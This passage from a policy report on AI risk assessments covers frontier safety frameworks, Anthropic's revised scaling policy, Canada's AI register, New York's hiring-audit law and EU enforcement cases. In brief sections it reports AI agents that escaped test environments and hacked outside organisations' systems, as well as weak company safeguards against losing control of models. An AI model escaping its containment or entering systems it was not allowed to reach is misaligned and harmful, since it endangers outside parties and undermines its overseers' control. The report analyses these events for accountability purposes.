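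Software can find the relevant law or notice a missing deletion date faster than a person can, but it is more likely to miss a harm that no one has written a rule for. It would be safer to let the software send any project to a human reviewer, but not to let the software or the product team waive human review for projects that affect children or people's safety.

### How many companies publish anything

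Outsiders can't easily count assessments, because companies seldom publish them. Microsoft and Meta give totals, but each company decides what counts as a review, so the numbers aren't comparable. Microsoft has published 20 "cards" for applications and platforms since January 2026. The cards describe what each product can do and where it falls short, which helps customers, but they don't show how the reviewers reached their decision.

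More is known about developers of the most capable models, because many of them promised at the 2024 AI Seoul Summit to publish a frontier safety framework. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) found in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that 12 companies had published one. Six others had promised a framework but had not published one: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. Alibaba and DeepSeek had done neither.

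A company with a framework may still not publish its assessments. For example, xAI promised in its framework to share evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without a model card.

### How a frontier safety framework works

A frontier safety framework links a model's abilities to the safeguards it needs. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI.

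To manage the risk that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, for example, a company sets a capability threshold, which describes how much help would be too much without extra protection. It tests the model at intervals and must add safeguards if the model reaches the threshold. These might include software that blocks dangerous requests and stronger protection against theft of the model. Staff test the safeguards and report the results. The company's leaders then decide whether to release the model, wait for better safeguards or stop developing it.

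This rule is checkable only if a company defines both the threshold and the safeguards precisely. OpenAI has one of the few numerical thresholds, for AI that speeds up AI research. A model reaches it if OpenAI can achieve a generation's worth of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and can sustain that pace for several months. Most companies use vaguer terms such as "meaningful uplift". None of the 12 companies sets a measurable standard for safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to bypass them.

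Even a well-defined threshold can be hard to apply. Anthropic (2026) explains that its models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer make a strong case that the risk is low. But passing them doesn't prove that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, which was also inconclusive, and more powerful models tend to appear before such studies finish. In uncertain cases the company has applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution, first activating a set called ASL-3 in May 2025.

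### Scores for 12 frameworks

Stelling and colleagues at the research organisation SaferAI scored the frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria form four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them with safeguards, and governance. A score of 0% means the framework doesn't mention a practice, and 100% means it meets the highest standard. Firm commitments score higher than phrases such as "we may consider".

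| Company | Overall score | Strongest group | Weakest group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | Governance (49%) | Analysing risks (21%) |
| OpenAI | 33% | Treating risks (38%) | Analysing risks (28%) |
| G42 | 24% | Governance (38%) | Identifying risks (17%) |
| Meta | 21% | Analysing risks (27%) | Governance (15%) |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | Treating risks (27%) | Governance (12%) |
| Microsoft | 18% | Treating risks (28%) | Identifying risks (7%) |
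| Amazon | 18% | Treating risks (23%) | Identifying risks (11%) |
| xAI | 16% | Identifying risks (22%) | Treating risks (5%) |
| NVIDIA | 16% | Governance (23%) | Analysing risks (11%) |
| Magic | 11% | Analysing risks (14%) | Treating risks (8%) |
| Naver | 10% | Governance (18%) | Identifying and analysing risks (7% each) |
| Cohere | 8% | Treating risks (12%) | Analysing risks (5%) |

The median company scores 18%. A company that matched the best score on every criterion would get 54%, so most could improve a lot by copying one another. The potential gain is largest in governance, where the median is 20% and matching the best scores would give 75%. Companies can adopt risk committees and internal audits from banking, but methods for analysing severe AI risks may not exist yet.

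The companies did best on explaining how they decide whether to go ahead with a model, with ten of the 12 scoring at least 50%. They did much worse on stating how much risk they would accept. OpenAI, for example, counts a harm as severe if it would kill or seriously injure thousands of people, or if the economic damage would run to hundreds of billions of dollars, but it doesn't say what probability of such harm it would tolerate. Without that figure, two executives could follow the same procedure and reach opposite decisions.

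Almost no company commits to looking for kinds of risk it hasn't already listed. Nine scored 0% on this, and none scored above 10%. Safeguards against losing control of a model were also weak, with a median score of 6%, and were mostly plans for research. No company promised to let outside evaluators write their reports without interference.

The scores measure written commitments, so they may underrate a company that doesn't publish its good practices and overrate one that breaks its promises. Anthropic has since replaced the version of its policy that was scored. SaferAI helped G42 write its framework, which came third. The ranking also depends partly on the criteria. Meta and Google DeepMind are almost level here, but AI Lab Watch, which covers more than frameworks, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Stelling and colleagues published quotations and reasons for all 780 scores, so readers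 can check them.

### Who can stop a frontier model

The frameworks also differ on who makes the final decision. This table shows four of them as they stood when SaferAI scored them:

| Company | Who advises | Who decides | What the board can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and recommends next steps | Company leaders, who can act without the group | Reverse the decision |
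| Anthropic | Staff and outside experts give feedback | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Receive the reports and approve changes to the policy |
| Microsoft | Not clearly defined | Senior executives with delegated authority | Not clearly defined |
| Naver | An internal AI centre and a working group | The board or its risk management committee | Make the decision itself |

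Only OpenAI and Naver scored above 25% for oversight by a board committee. At most companies, the chief executive has wide discretion. Only Anthropic clearly described an executive post for managing these risks. But its Responsible Scaling Officer both helps approve models and checks that the company follows its policy, and Stelling and colleagues couldn't tell whether the post was meant to make decisions or to challenge them. In industries such as banking, companies usually separate those jobs so that someone without a stake in the launch can object.

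Advice can still influence a decision if ignoring it has consequences. OpenAI's leaders can overrule their advisers, for instance, but the board can ask for the reports and reverse the decision. This works only if the directors learn about the disagreement before the release.

### What the law adds

Two sets of rules now give frontier frameworks some legal force. The EU AI Act imposes duties on providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic (very large-scale) risks. Providers can show they comply by signing the EU's Code of Practice. Signatories must give the EU AI Office a framework that meets the Code's risk management criteria, and must report on safety and security.

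California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that also covers models they use only internally, and to submit quarterly reports on catastrophic risk. A company that doesn't follow its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, but Stelling and colleagues point out that it isn't clear what counts as a violation.

This uncertainty could encourage companies to make vague promises. "We may consider pausing" is a much harder promise to break than "we will pause if the safeguards fail." SB 53 therefore risks legal endogeneity, in which companies set the standard they are held to. The EU's Code leaves less room for this because it sets criteria for what a framework must contain.

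Some companies had already weakened the wording of their commitments. Between February and August 2025, xAI changed "would" to "may" in several commitments and dropped its promise to have outsiders test its safeguards. Google DeepMind removed the names of three councils that oversaw its framework and referred instead to an "appropriate governance function". Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for these changes. They accept that a company may have good reasons to revise a commitment, and recommend that companies publish a log of changes with the reason for each.

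### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

In the best-known change, Anthropic dropped a public commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards. The commitment had been part of its Responsible Scaling Policy until version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026. Many people had taken it as a promise to pause if necessary. In AI Now Institute's *Anthropic loosens safety pledge to compete with its AI peers*, co-director Sarah Myers West describes the original pledge as one to stop building models if their abilities outstripped the company's control.

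According to Williams and Freund, the first version of Anthropic's policy allowed the company to relax its restrictions only in an extreme emergency. A footnote in the second version also allowed it to lower its safeguards if a competitor reached the same threshold without equivalent safeguards.

Anthropic gives three main reasons for the change. Test results near the thresholds were too ambiguous to persuade other companies or governments to act. US politics had turned away from regulation and towards growth and competitiveness. One company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards alone. For example, the research organisation RAND considers the highest security level it defines, meant to stop the most capable attackers, "currently not possible".

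Competition affects these decisions. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that one executive told TIME unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic argues that if it paused alone, less careful developers could take the lead and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. It also says its old policy gave it a reason not to admit that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause.

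Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now separates what the company will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic still commits to its existing ASL-3 safeguards but includes tougher security standards only as recommendations. Every three to six months, it will publish a "Risk Report" covering its public models and any internal ones that pose significant extra risk. It also publishes nonbinding safety goals. If Anthropic goes ahead partly because competitors already pose similar risks, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report.

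TheZvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely regard the change as a broken promise, and that some now think AI companies' safety commitments are worthless. Williams and Freund were also worried at first, because the change makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks and gives other companies an excuse to weaken their own policies. They note that Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress. An outside review of a Risk Report is mandatory only if the model is extremely capable and Anthropic considers the published report heavily redacted.

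They became more positive after studying the details. Anthropic hadn't lowered any existing safeguards, and the reports would explain its decisions on internal models, something no other frontier developer did in a structured way. They also thought it was better for the company to be open about the limits of a promise than to leave one in place that it wouldn't keep.

That is a good argument for telling the truth about the policy, but it doesn't address the critics' main point. A promise to pause is most valuable when pausing requires a large sacrifice, and Anthropic withdrew its promise before reaching the levels where it expected the sacrifice to be greatest. Nobody outside the company could make it keep the promise. A regulator or customer should therefore treat a voluntary framework as a statement of current policy and check its date. Anthropic had issued three further versions by 26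 May, each with a marked-up copy showing the changes.

### When a safety test does the harm

A release decision cannot prevent harm that happens during testing. In 2026, some companies' models entered real outside systems during safety tests.

Companies need to assess the risks of a dangerous test before they run it. Someone outside the test team should confirm that the model can't reach real systems, watch what it does and have the power to stop it. The test plan should also say who will contact an outside organisation if the test harms it, because its staff didn't agree to take part and may not know they have been harmed.

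### Catastrophes and everyday harms

Frontier frameworks mostly leave out the wrongful arrests, lost benefits and unfair rejections that civil society organisations often worry about. Nine of the 12 companies monitor only two to four areas, such as cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. xAI's limit for misuse is more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or attacks on critical infrastructure. A chatbot could give thousands of people bad advice about their benefits without coming near that limit.

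In choosing risks, OpenAI and Meta concentrate on harms that are severe, new, and sudden or impossible to remedy. Discrimination in hiring is an old problem that usually builds up slowly, so it is unlikely to qualify however many people it affects. Harms familiar from daily life can still qualify, though, such as the widespread losses from fraud and scams on Meta's list of catastrophic outcomes.

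Companies reply that they deal with other harms elsewhere. Google DeepMind says its framework complements Google's existing responsibility and safety practices. Microsoft separately reviews uses that affect people's rights and life opportunities, which supports this reply. It has also introduced a policy on emotional dependence on chatbots, with extra protection for young people. Dividing the work makes sense because the experts who test whether a model could help make a weapon may know little about how it treats disabled job applicants.

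Frontier risks get more outside attention than harms from everyday products. SB 53 and the safety part of the EU's Code deal with frontier risks, while many everyday products depend mainly on a company's internal review. That review can fail. According to EPIC, Meta changed its rules on chatbots that had sexual conversations with minors only after several news outlets had reported on them. If a company says another process covers such harms, it should be able to name the person in charge of that process and say how many products that person has stopped.

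## Publication, outside review and penalties

An organisation that assesses its own system is accountable for the result when outsiders can read the assessment, someone independent checks it, and the organisation faces penalties for a poor or missing assessment. Governments can set up each of these conditions in several ways, and the table shows what the main options would mean for the benefits agency and its fraud model.

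| | Option | What happens with the fraud model | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publication | Full text | Anyone can read the error rates, the ratings and the reasons for them | The agency may write with a future lawsuit in mind |
| | Summary | Claimants get two pages on the purpose, the risks and how to complain | The agency chooses what to leave out |
| | Register entry | A public list gives the model's name, purpose and supplier | Readers learn that the model exists, but not whom it could harm |
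| Outside review | Peer review | An academic comments on the assessment before launch | The agency often picks the reviewer and can ignore the advice |
| | Auditor | A firm tests the model against set criteria every year | The agency pays the firm, and the criteria may be narrow |
| | Regulator | Officials can demand documents and question staff | Officials have time for only a few cases |
| Consequences | Fine | The agency pays for a poor assessment | The model can keep running, and the public pays the fine |
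| | Order | The regulator suspends the model until the assessment is adequate | The regulator needs the legal power and has to act quickly |
| | Court ruling | A judge declares the use unlawful | A claimant has to bring the case and wait for the result |

These work best together. A regulator with the power to impose large fines, for example, is little use if it never sees the assessment.

An auditor's independence depends partly on who chooses and pays the firm. Birhane and colleagues count any auditor with a contract with the organisation under review as "internal", even a separate firm hired to meet a legal duty. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires large platforms to hire "independent auditors", who are internal by that definition. A government could instead choose and pay the auditors.

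### Canada's register of 409 systems

Canadian government departments must publish the results of each AIA. In November 2025 the government also released a register of AI systems across federal bodies, with a short entry for each system.

In *Bureaucratic Silences*, Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) analysed all 409 entries, from 42 departments and agencies. They first counted the answers in fields such as the system's users, developer and stage of development. They then coded what departments wrote in their descriptions about the algorithm, the administrative process around it and the judgement of staff, treating omissions as findings. One researcher did the first round of coding and settled disagreements with the other three. They didn't measure how often they would have coded an entry the same way independently. They studied only the register, so their results don't show how well any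 system works.

| What the entries show | Result |
|---|---|
| Systems meant for government employees | 86.3% |
| Systems still in development | 44% |
| Systems already in operation | 39% |
| Systems developed in-house | 43.3% |
| Systems from outside vendors | 38.1% |
| Systems from Microsoft, the largest vendor | 46 |
| Systems that use personal information | 21.4% |
| Entries that don't specify data practices | 24.4% |

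These entries contain a fair amount about purchasing, but much less about how the systems affect people. Departments seldom described how they train staff to interpret a result or recognise a mistake. In many entries for systems that classify or summarise documents, they didn't mention that the system can be wrong.

The most worrying example is SSAName3, which the Canada Border Services Agency uses to flag high-risk travellers and goods. It draws on 28 banks of personal information, more than any other system in the register. Yet its entry contains almost nothing on how officers review its flags, so a traveller can't tell from it whether an officer may dismiss a flag or whether a flag automatically leads to a search.

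Some systems may be missing from the register altogether. About 160 of the more than 200 federal departments and agencies have no entries, and the register doesn't show whether they use no AI or just didn't report any. Chinook, a tool that immigration officers use to process visa and permit applications, isn't listed by name. Das and colleagues can't tell whether the immigration department left it out or described it under another name, and an applicant who had read about Chinook in the news couldn't tell either.

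The employment insurance model that scored 30 points on the Canadian AIA is also in the register. The register entry explains what the model is for, but only the full published questionnaire contains the department's individual answers, including the two that contradicted each other.

Full questionnaires are much harder to find. Das and colleagues noticed few completed assessments among the register's entries. They also cite the TAG Register, a university project that tracks automated tools in Canadian government. It found public government assessments for only 4% of 303 tools, or about 12. Departments didn't necessarily break the rules on the other 291, because the duty covers only automated decision systems. A translation tool, for example, wouldn't need an assessment. The government could settle the question by adding a field to its own register for either a link to the assessment or the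 reason the system doesn't need one.

### New York's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144 combines publication, outside review and fines. Since July 2023, employers that use certain automated tools to hire or promote people have had to commission an independent bias audit every year, post the results on their websites and tell candidates about the tool. The auditor compares selection or scoring rates by sex, race and ethnicity, using ratios like those in the four-fifths rule. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a very low one and still comply, although it may face a claim under other discrimination laws.

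The law covers a tool only if it replaces human judgement or "substantially assists" it. A tool meets this test if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. If the supermarket chain hired in New York, its filter would be covered, because it rejects 40,000 applications by score alone. Another chain could use the same filter, give slightly more weight to applicants' availability, and decide that the law didn't apply, and nobody outside the company could easily check whether that was right.

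*Null Compliance* (2024) is the best-known early study of the law. In autumn 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each, as a determined job seeker might. Researchers then checked what the students had found. Eighteen employers had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice to candidates. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit and 12 had posted a notice.

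These numbers don't show that the other employers broke the law. An employer without a posted audit might not use such a tool, might have decided that the law didn't cover its tool, might have hidden the audit deep in its website, or might have commissioned an audit and kept it private. Outsiders can therefore count the employers that comply but not those that don't. The researchers call this uncertainty "null compliance". Of 26 companies that replied to their questions, 23 said that the law didn't apply to them. One company said it used such tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York, so the law did affect some decisions.

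The published results were suspiciously good. Only nine of 386 ratios were below the four-fifths threshold of 0.8, but auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below it. Several auditors also had clients who paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post the results. *Null Compliance* offers a plausible motive: a poor published result could help a federal regulator or a rejected applicant sue the employer. The evidence is consistent with this motive but doesn't prove it.

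Even honest publication did little to help job seekers. The students clicked through an average of 19 pages when searching for an audit, and often didn't find one. None of the reports included enough explanation to help an applicant decide whether to apply. The city's rules allow employers to leave out ratios for groups that make up less than 2% of the data, and employers omitted 20% of the ratios for this reason. Most of the omitted results were for Indigenous groups.

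The study came months after the law took effect, and its sample leaned towards employers that hire Cornell graduates. The students didn't submit applications, so they couldn't see notices that employers sent to applicants later. The study's main lesson about the law's design has held up better than its counts. The city could remove much of the uncertainty by running one public database and requiring every large employer to either file an audit there or declare that it uses no covered tool. Officials could then prove a violation by showing that a declaration was false.

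### When auditors checked the regulator

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law mainly by responding to complaints. This method is weak for regulating hiring software because rejected applicants may not know that software scored them. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025.

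The review found enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's 311 helpline about automated hiring tools, and 75% of the calls never reached the department. The department had checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, but the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential problems when they checked the same companies. City officials also did not follow their own enforcement workbook or consult the city's technology office.

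The law allows fines of up to $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation. If officials notice only one violation in 17, the expected fine falls to about $32,000 a year, and only companies whose audits they examine face it. An employer might consider that cheaper than publishing evidence that could be used against it in a discrimination lawsuit.

The department accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations. It agreed to route complaints properly, train staff, write down its procedures and, where appropriate, interview employers and ask for demonstrations of their tools. Demonstrations could help most because officials could see how much weight recruiters give to a score instead of relying on the employer's description.

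The city's oversight of its own AI has a similar weakness. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) describes another state audit, which criticised the city for relying on agencies to report their own AI tools. A city spokesperson replied that the annual report in March had listed a record number of tools. That is progress, but the total doesn't show how many tools went unreported.

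### Cases about the assessment itself

Regulators and courts in Europe have gone further than New York. In several cases they have examined whether an organisation had an assessment, or whether its assessment was good enough.

**TikTok Lite.** The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires very large platforms to assess systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms to users or society, every year and before launching any feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. In April 2024 TikTok launched TikTok Lite in France and Spain, an app that gave adult users points for watching videos and inviting friends. Users could exchange the points for rewards such as Amazon vouchers. The European Commission worried that the scheme was addictive and that children could join.

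On 17 April the Commission gave TikTok 24 hours to hand over its risk assessment (Lacourt, 2024, *European Commission opens proceedings against TikTok*). TikTok missed that deadline and its extensions. On 22 April the Commission opened formal proceedings and warned that it intended to suspend the TikTok Lite rewards scheme. TikTok suspended the scheme itself two days later. In August it promised to withdraw the scheme from the EU permanently and not to launch a substitute, and the Commission made those promises binding (European Commission, 2024, *TikTok commits to permanently withdraw TikTok Lite Rewards programme from the EU*). TikTok could now be fined for breaking them, without further argument over whether the scheme is harmful.

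In early 2023 Snap added My AI, a chatbot that used OpenAI's technology, to its messaging app Snapchat. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), opened an investigation that June. In October the ICO provisionally found that Snap had not adequately assessed the privacy risks to several million UK users, including children aged 13 to 17. The ICO warned that Snap might have to stop offering the chatbot in the UK until it completed an adequate assessment.

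Snap wrote a more thorough assessment and showed the ICO its safeguards. In May 2024 the ICO concluded that Snap now complied with the law and closed the case without a fine. The assessment rules succeeded, but their benefit to users was limited because children had already been chatting with My AI for about a year.

**Facial recognition in Cardiff.** Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, challenged South Wales Police over cameras that compared the faces of passers-by with a watchlist. In August 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled in his favour on three of his five grounds. It held that the rules left officers too much discretion over whom to put on the watchlist and where to use the cameras. The force's data protection impact assessment had wrongly assumed that the cameras did not infringe the right to privacy, so it failed to deal properly with the risks to people's rights or the measures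 needed to reduce them.

The third ground was equality, because the force had never checked, directly or through an independent tester, whether the software was biased by race or sex. The supplier had refused, for commercial reasons, to release details of its training data. The judges found the refusal understandable but held that it didn't relieve the police of their legal duty to check. The court declared the force's use of the software unlawful but didn't ban facial recognition, and the force later returned to using it.

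In May 2026 the European Commission fined the shopping platform Temu €200 million over its 2024 risk assessment. Temu had relied on general information about online shopping instead of evidence about its own service, according to the Commission's *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026). The Commission's evidence indicated that EU shoppers were very likely to come across illegal products on the platform. Temu had also not examined whether its recommender system promoted such products, according to *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement* (Sarah K, 2026), a review for the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate.

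After the fine, Temu had until 28 August to submit a plan for correcting its assessment, according to Lewis Silkin's *European Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026). A board of national regulators then had a month to comment, and the Commission had another month to decide and set a timetable. If Temu doesn't comply, the Commission can impose repeated penalties. This procedure is slow, but it makes it harder for a company to pay one fine and keep its old assessment.

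### Grok and the cases still open

The most serious open case concerns Grok, the chatbot on the social network X. In late 2025 and early 2026, users could ask Grok to alter photos of real people, and some used it to make photos of children look undressed. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, puts the number of child sexual abuse images it produced at 23,000 or more.

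On 26 January 2026, the European Commission opened an investigation into whether X properly assessed Grok's risks, and whether it sent the Commission the separate report that the Digital Services Act requires before a launch of this kind (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The investigation was still open in early December.

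X had published three annual risk reports, and Vergnolle found that none mentioned Grok. In one, X rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item" and considered its controls adequate. Vergnolle argues that X should have included Grok because it is either part of X's service or a related system. If the Commission agrees, its decision could set a useful precedent for other self-assessments, because a platform that chooses which of its connected products to assess can produce a careful report that leaves out the dangerous one.

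In a separate case, the EU fined X €120 million in December 2025 for transparency failures, including misleading blue checkmarks and an advertising archive that researchers could not use reliably (Pingen, 2026, *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*). X has asked the EU's General Court to annul the fine, and in September 2026 the US Justice Department applied to support X, according to Cook and Chan (2026) in *EU vows to defend its stand against X*. A company with enough money and political support can therefore keep a penalty in dispute long after the regulator announces it.

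The Commission has also reached preliminary findings against other platforms, which can still contest them:

- It described Meta's assessment of the risks to children under 13 on Facebook and Instagram as "incomplete and arbitrary". Sarah K reports that Meta had not taken enough account of outside evidence on how many young children use the services.
- On 6 November 2026 it criticised TikTok's assessment of its "For You" feed, which can show a user one video after another about sadness or body image. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* also covers the company's safeguards.
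- On 3 December it found that Meta had not properly assessed how likely or severe scam advertising was. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) gives the example of AI-generated advertisements in which public figures appear to recommend an investment. Meta had identified the risk, but it stayed largely unchanged through four annual reports. A final decision could bring a fine of up to 6% of Meta's worldwide turnover.

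The scam case shows why old assessments are worth keeping. A company can describe a risk in one report and promise to reduce it, but a regulator has to compare several years of reports to see that the company keeps describing the same problem.

### What the successful cases have in common

| Case | Fault | Result | Time from formal start to result |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok Lite | TikTok supplied no assessment | Permanent withdrawal of the rewards | 105 days |
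| Snap's My AI | Too little on the risks to users (provisional finding) | A fuller assessment, while the chatbot stayed available | About 11 months |
| Temu | Evidence about the sector instead of the service | Fine and a compulsory action plan | About 19 months |
| Bridges | A wrong assumption about privacy, and no check for bias | A declaration that the use was unlawful | Nearly two years |

In all four cases, the law already required the organisation to assess the risks, so nobody had to prove first that a particular person had suffered harm. The authorities could identify the fault without seeing the system's code, using the assessment, or proof that none existed, and a clear idea of what it should contain. A civil society organisation can often find faults in a published assessment the same way, by looking for evidence so general that it would fit any company in the sector or for a safeguard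 that nobody has tested.

The power to stop a product mattered more than the size of the fine. TikTok suspended its rewards two days after the Commission threatened to suspend them, and never paid a fine over them. Snap improved its assessment while it risked losing My AI in the UK. Temu's much larger penalty came after a long investigation, during which people could still buy from the site.

So far, though, authorities have mostly succeeded against assessments that were missing, generic or legally mistaken. It is harder to show that a detailed assessment with plenty of evidence reached the wrong conclusion. The Commission is attempting something closer to this in its pending cases against Meta, where it is questioning how the company weighed evidence and rated the risk.

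These cases also come from a small group of well-known products. The Commission supervises the largest platforms directly, while a regulator that receives FRIAs could have thousands of deployers to watch. It also doesn't have to approve the FRIAs it receives. The regulator could learn from New York's mistake by checking a random sample each year and asking for the tests that support the answers, even when nobody has complained.

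### Do the EU's rules reach safety tests?

The next cases may concern the companies that build the most capable models. On 4 December 2026 Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other organisations' systems. By mid-October the Commission had reportedly asked them how they contain and test their models (*EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*, The Next Web, October 2026).

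According to The Next Web, some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers such tests. The exemption applies to research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market. This makes sense because a company should be able to find out whether a model is dangerous without first meeting all the requirements for a finished product. But on the lawyers' reading, a company that tested an unreleased model wouldn't have to give the Commission an assessment of the test, even if the model attacked someone else's server.

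The exclusion doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, and the Commission could argue that this includes a model entering a real company's network. The companies could answer that the Act uses "testing in real-world conditions" to mean planned trials of a product, not accidents. The Commission would have a stronger case under the duties for general-purpose models that pose systemic risks, since these expressly include risks from a model's development. The exclusion also looks like a weak defence for any model that was already on sale when the company tested it.

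The exemption makes sense as long as the people who could be harmed are inside the company and know about the test, but much less once outsiders are exposed, since they bear the risk of an unreleased product without any of the protections that come with a released one. If the Commission finds a breach, it can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, though a clear ruling on the exemption would probably matter more to the industry.

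### Trade secrets, security and candour

Organisations give three main reasons for keeping assessments private: competitors could copy their technology, attackers could exploit what they learn, and employees might write less honestly.

**Trade secrets** are a better reason for withholding part of an assessment than for withholding all of it. A competitor could use a model's code or training data, but would learn little from knowing that the fraud model wrongly flags 5% of honest claimants. Secrecy can also stop buyers from assessing the tools they use. *Null Compliance* points out that employers and their auditors usually can't see the inner workings and training data of a vendor's tool. Since the Bridges ruling, a UK public body can't use its supplier's secrecy as an excuse for not checking a tool's effect on equality.

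**Security** deserves more weight. If the benefits agency published every input that triggers a flag, fraudsters could avoid them. Das and colleagues accept that some vague entries in Canada's register, such as those for security tools, may be vague on purpose. But the need for secrecy varies within one assessment, so the agency should decide line by line:

| Information about the fraud model | Who should see it |
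|---|---|
| Purpose, people affected and complaints route | Everyone |
| Error rates for each group and how the team measured them | Everyone, unless a group is so small that the figures could identify someone |
| Time investigators have for each flagged claim | Everyone |
| Inputs and thresholds that a fraudster could exploit | The regulator and independent reviewers |
| Security weaknesses that the agency hasn't fixed | The regulator, until the agency fixes them |

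The DSA works in a similar way. Platforms publish their risk assessments and audit reports. They may remove confidential or security-sensitive passages, but they must give the authorities the complete text and explain the removals. How well this works depends on the officials who read the complete version. For the most secret systems, such as those of border agencies, independent reviewers with security clearance could publish their conclusions without the details.

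The hardest objection to answer is that publishing assessments may make them less candid. An engineer who writes "this feature will probably hurt some teenagers" may worry about having to read that sentence aloud in court. If her company publishes every assessment, its lawyers may ask her to write "potential impacts on younger users" instead. Readers then learn less from the published document, and the managers who decide on the launch may also lose a clear warning.

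New York's experience suggests that the fear is reasonable, although the problem there was that employers apparently withheld whole audits. An employer that publishes a bad ratio takes a larger risk than one that publishes nothing, because it creates evidence against itself and the other can claim that the law doesn't apply. *Null Compliance* notes that no federal body has offered employers a safe harbour, meaning protection from liability for what they disclose under a local law like this one.

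A regulator could offer a safe harbour by agreeing not to fine an employer for a poor result that it publishes promptly and corrects by a set date. This protection shouldn't stop a rejected applicant from suing, or an employer could discriminate against her and escape liability by admitting it. The penalty for hiding an audit should also be higher than the penalty for a bad result, so that employers lose less by publishing.

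Companies can also protect frank discussion by keeping early drafts and interview notes private while publishing the final findings, the test results and the reasons for the decision. A regulator investigating a serious harm should still have access to the private material. Some engineers will hold back even then, but many already have a reason to, because the managers who read their assessments also decide on their promotions.

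Keeping assessments private does not guarantee that companies will do them, either. The Commission asked TikTok only to send its risk assessment to officials, and still received nothing. Researchers could measure how much publication reduces candour. They could give several teams the same system with known faults, tell half the teams that their assessment will be public, and compare how many faults each group writes down.

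## Whether assessments change what gets built

An assessment has an effect if it makes an organisation do something it would not otherwise have done. The benefits agency might redesign its fraud model, for instance by dropping an input that puts disabled claimants at a disadvantage. It might restrict the model so that it can flag a claim but not stop a payment, or it might cancel the launch. The most important effect is less harm to claimants, because an agency can change a design without helping anyone.

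Researchers have done little to measure whether risk assessments change what developers build. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of how companies try to build AI responsibly, through risk assessments and related work such as fairness testing. Of these studies, 106 relied mainly on interviews and only two included controlled experiments. Interviews show what people say they do, but not how their products would have differed without an assessment.

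### Why the effect is hard to see

Nobody can observe the same product with and without an assessment, so the assessment's effect is hard to measure. Comparing companies that assess their products with companies that don't is misleading, because those that choose to may be more careful anyway. Comparing a product before and after its assessment is also risky, because other events in the meantime may have changed it. In San José, for example, a newspaper article did more than the assessment to make the city act.

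A record of design changes can understate an assessment's effect, because an engineer who expects reviewers to reject an idea may never propose it. It can also overstate the effect, because a team can credit the assessment with a change it had already planned. A dated copy of the design from before the assessment would expose the second error, but it wouldn't reveal the ideas that nobody proposed.

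Harm after launch is even harder to measure. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of five years of real decisions at a public employment agency, notes that there are few independent evaluations of AI systems in use in the public sector. Without records of such decisions, an agency can't tell whether an assessed system treats people better than the process it replaced.

Under Canada's scoring, systems that score 50% and 51% are nearly alike, but only the one at 51% needs a person to make the final decision. Researchers could compare what happens to people affected by systems on either side of that line. The comparison would be useful only if enough systems scored close to the line and departments hadn't adjusted their answers to stay below it.

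### Evidence from a class and a company

*Assessing AI Impact Assessments* (Johnson and Heidari, 2023) describes a trial of three impact assessment forms with 38 students in an 80-minute university class in March 2023. The forms were the Canadian AIA, Microsoft's template and one from the US CIO Council, a group of federal technology chiefs. Teams of three or four students played the staff of a company with a lifelike video chatbot. Half the teams assessed a general-purpose version, and the other half assessed one that interviewed job applicants.

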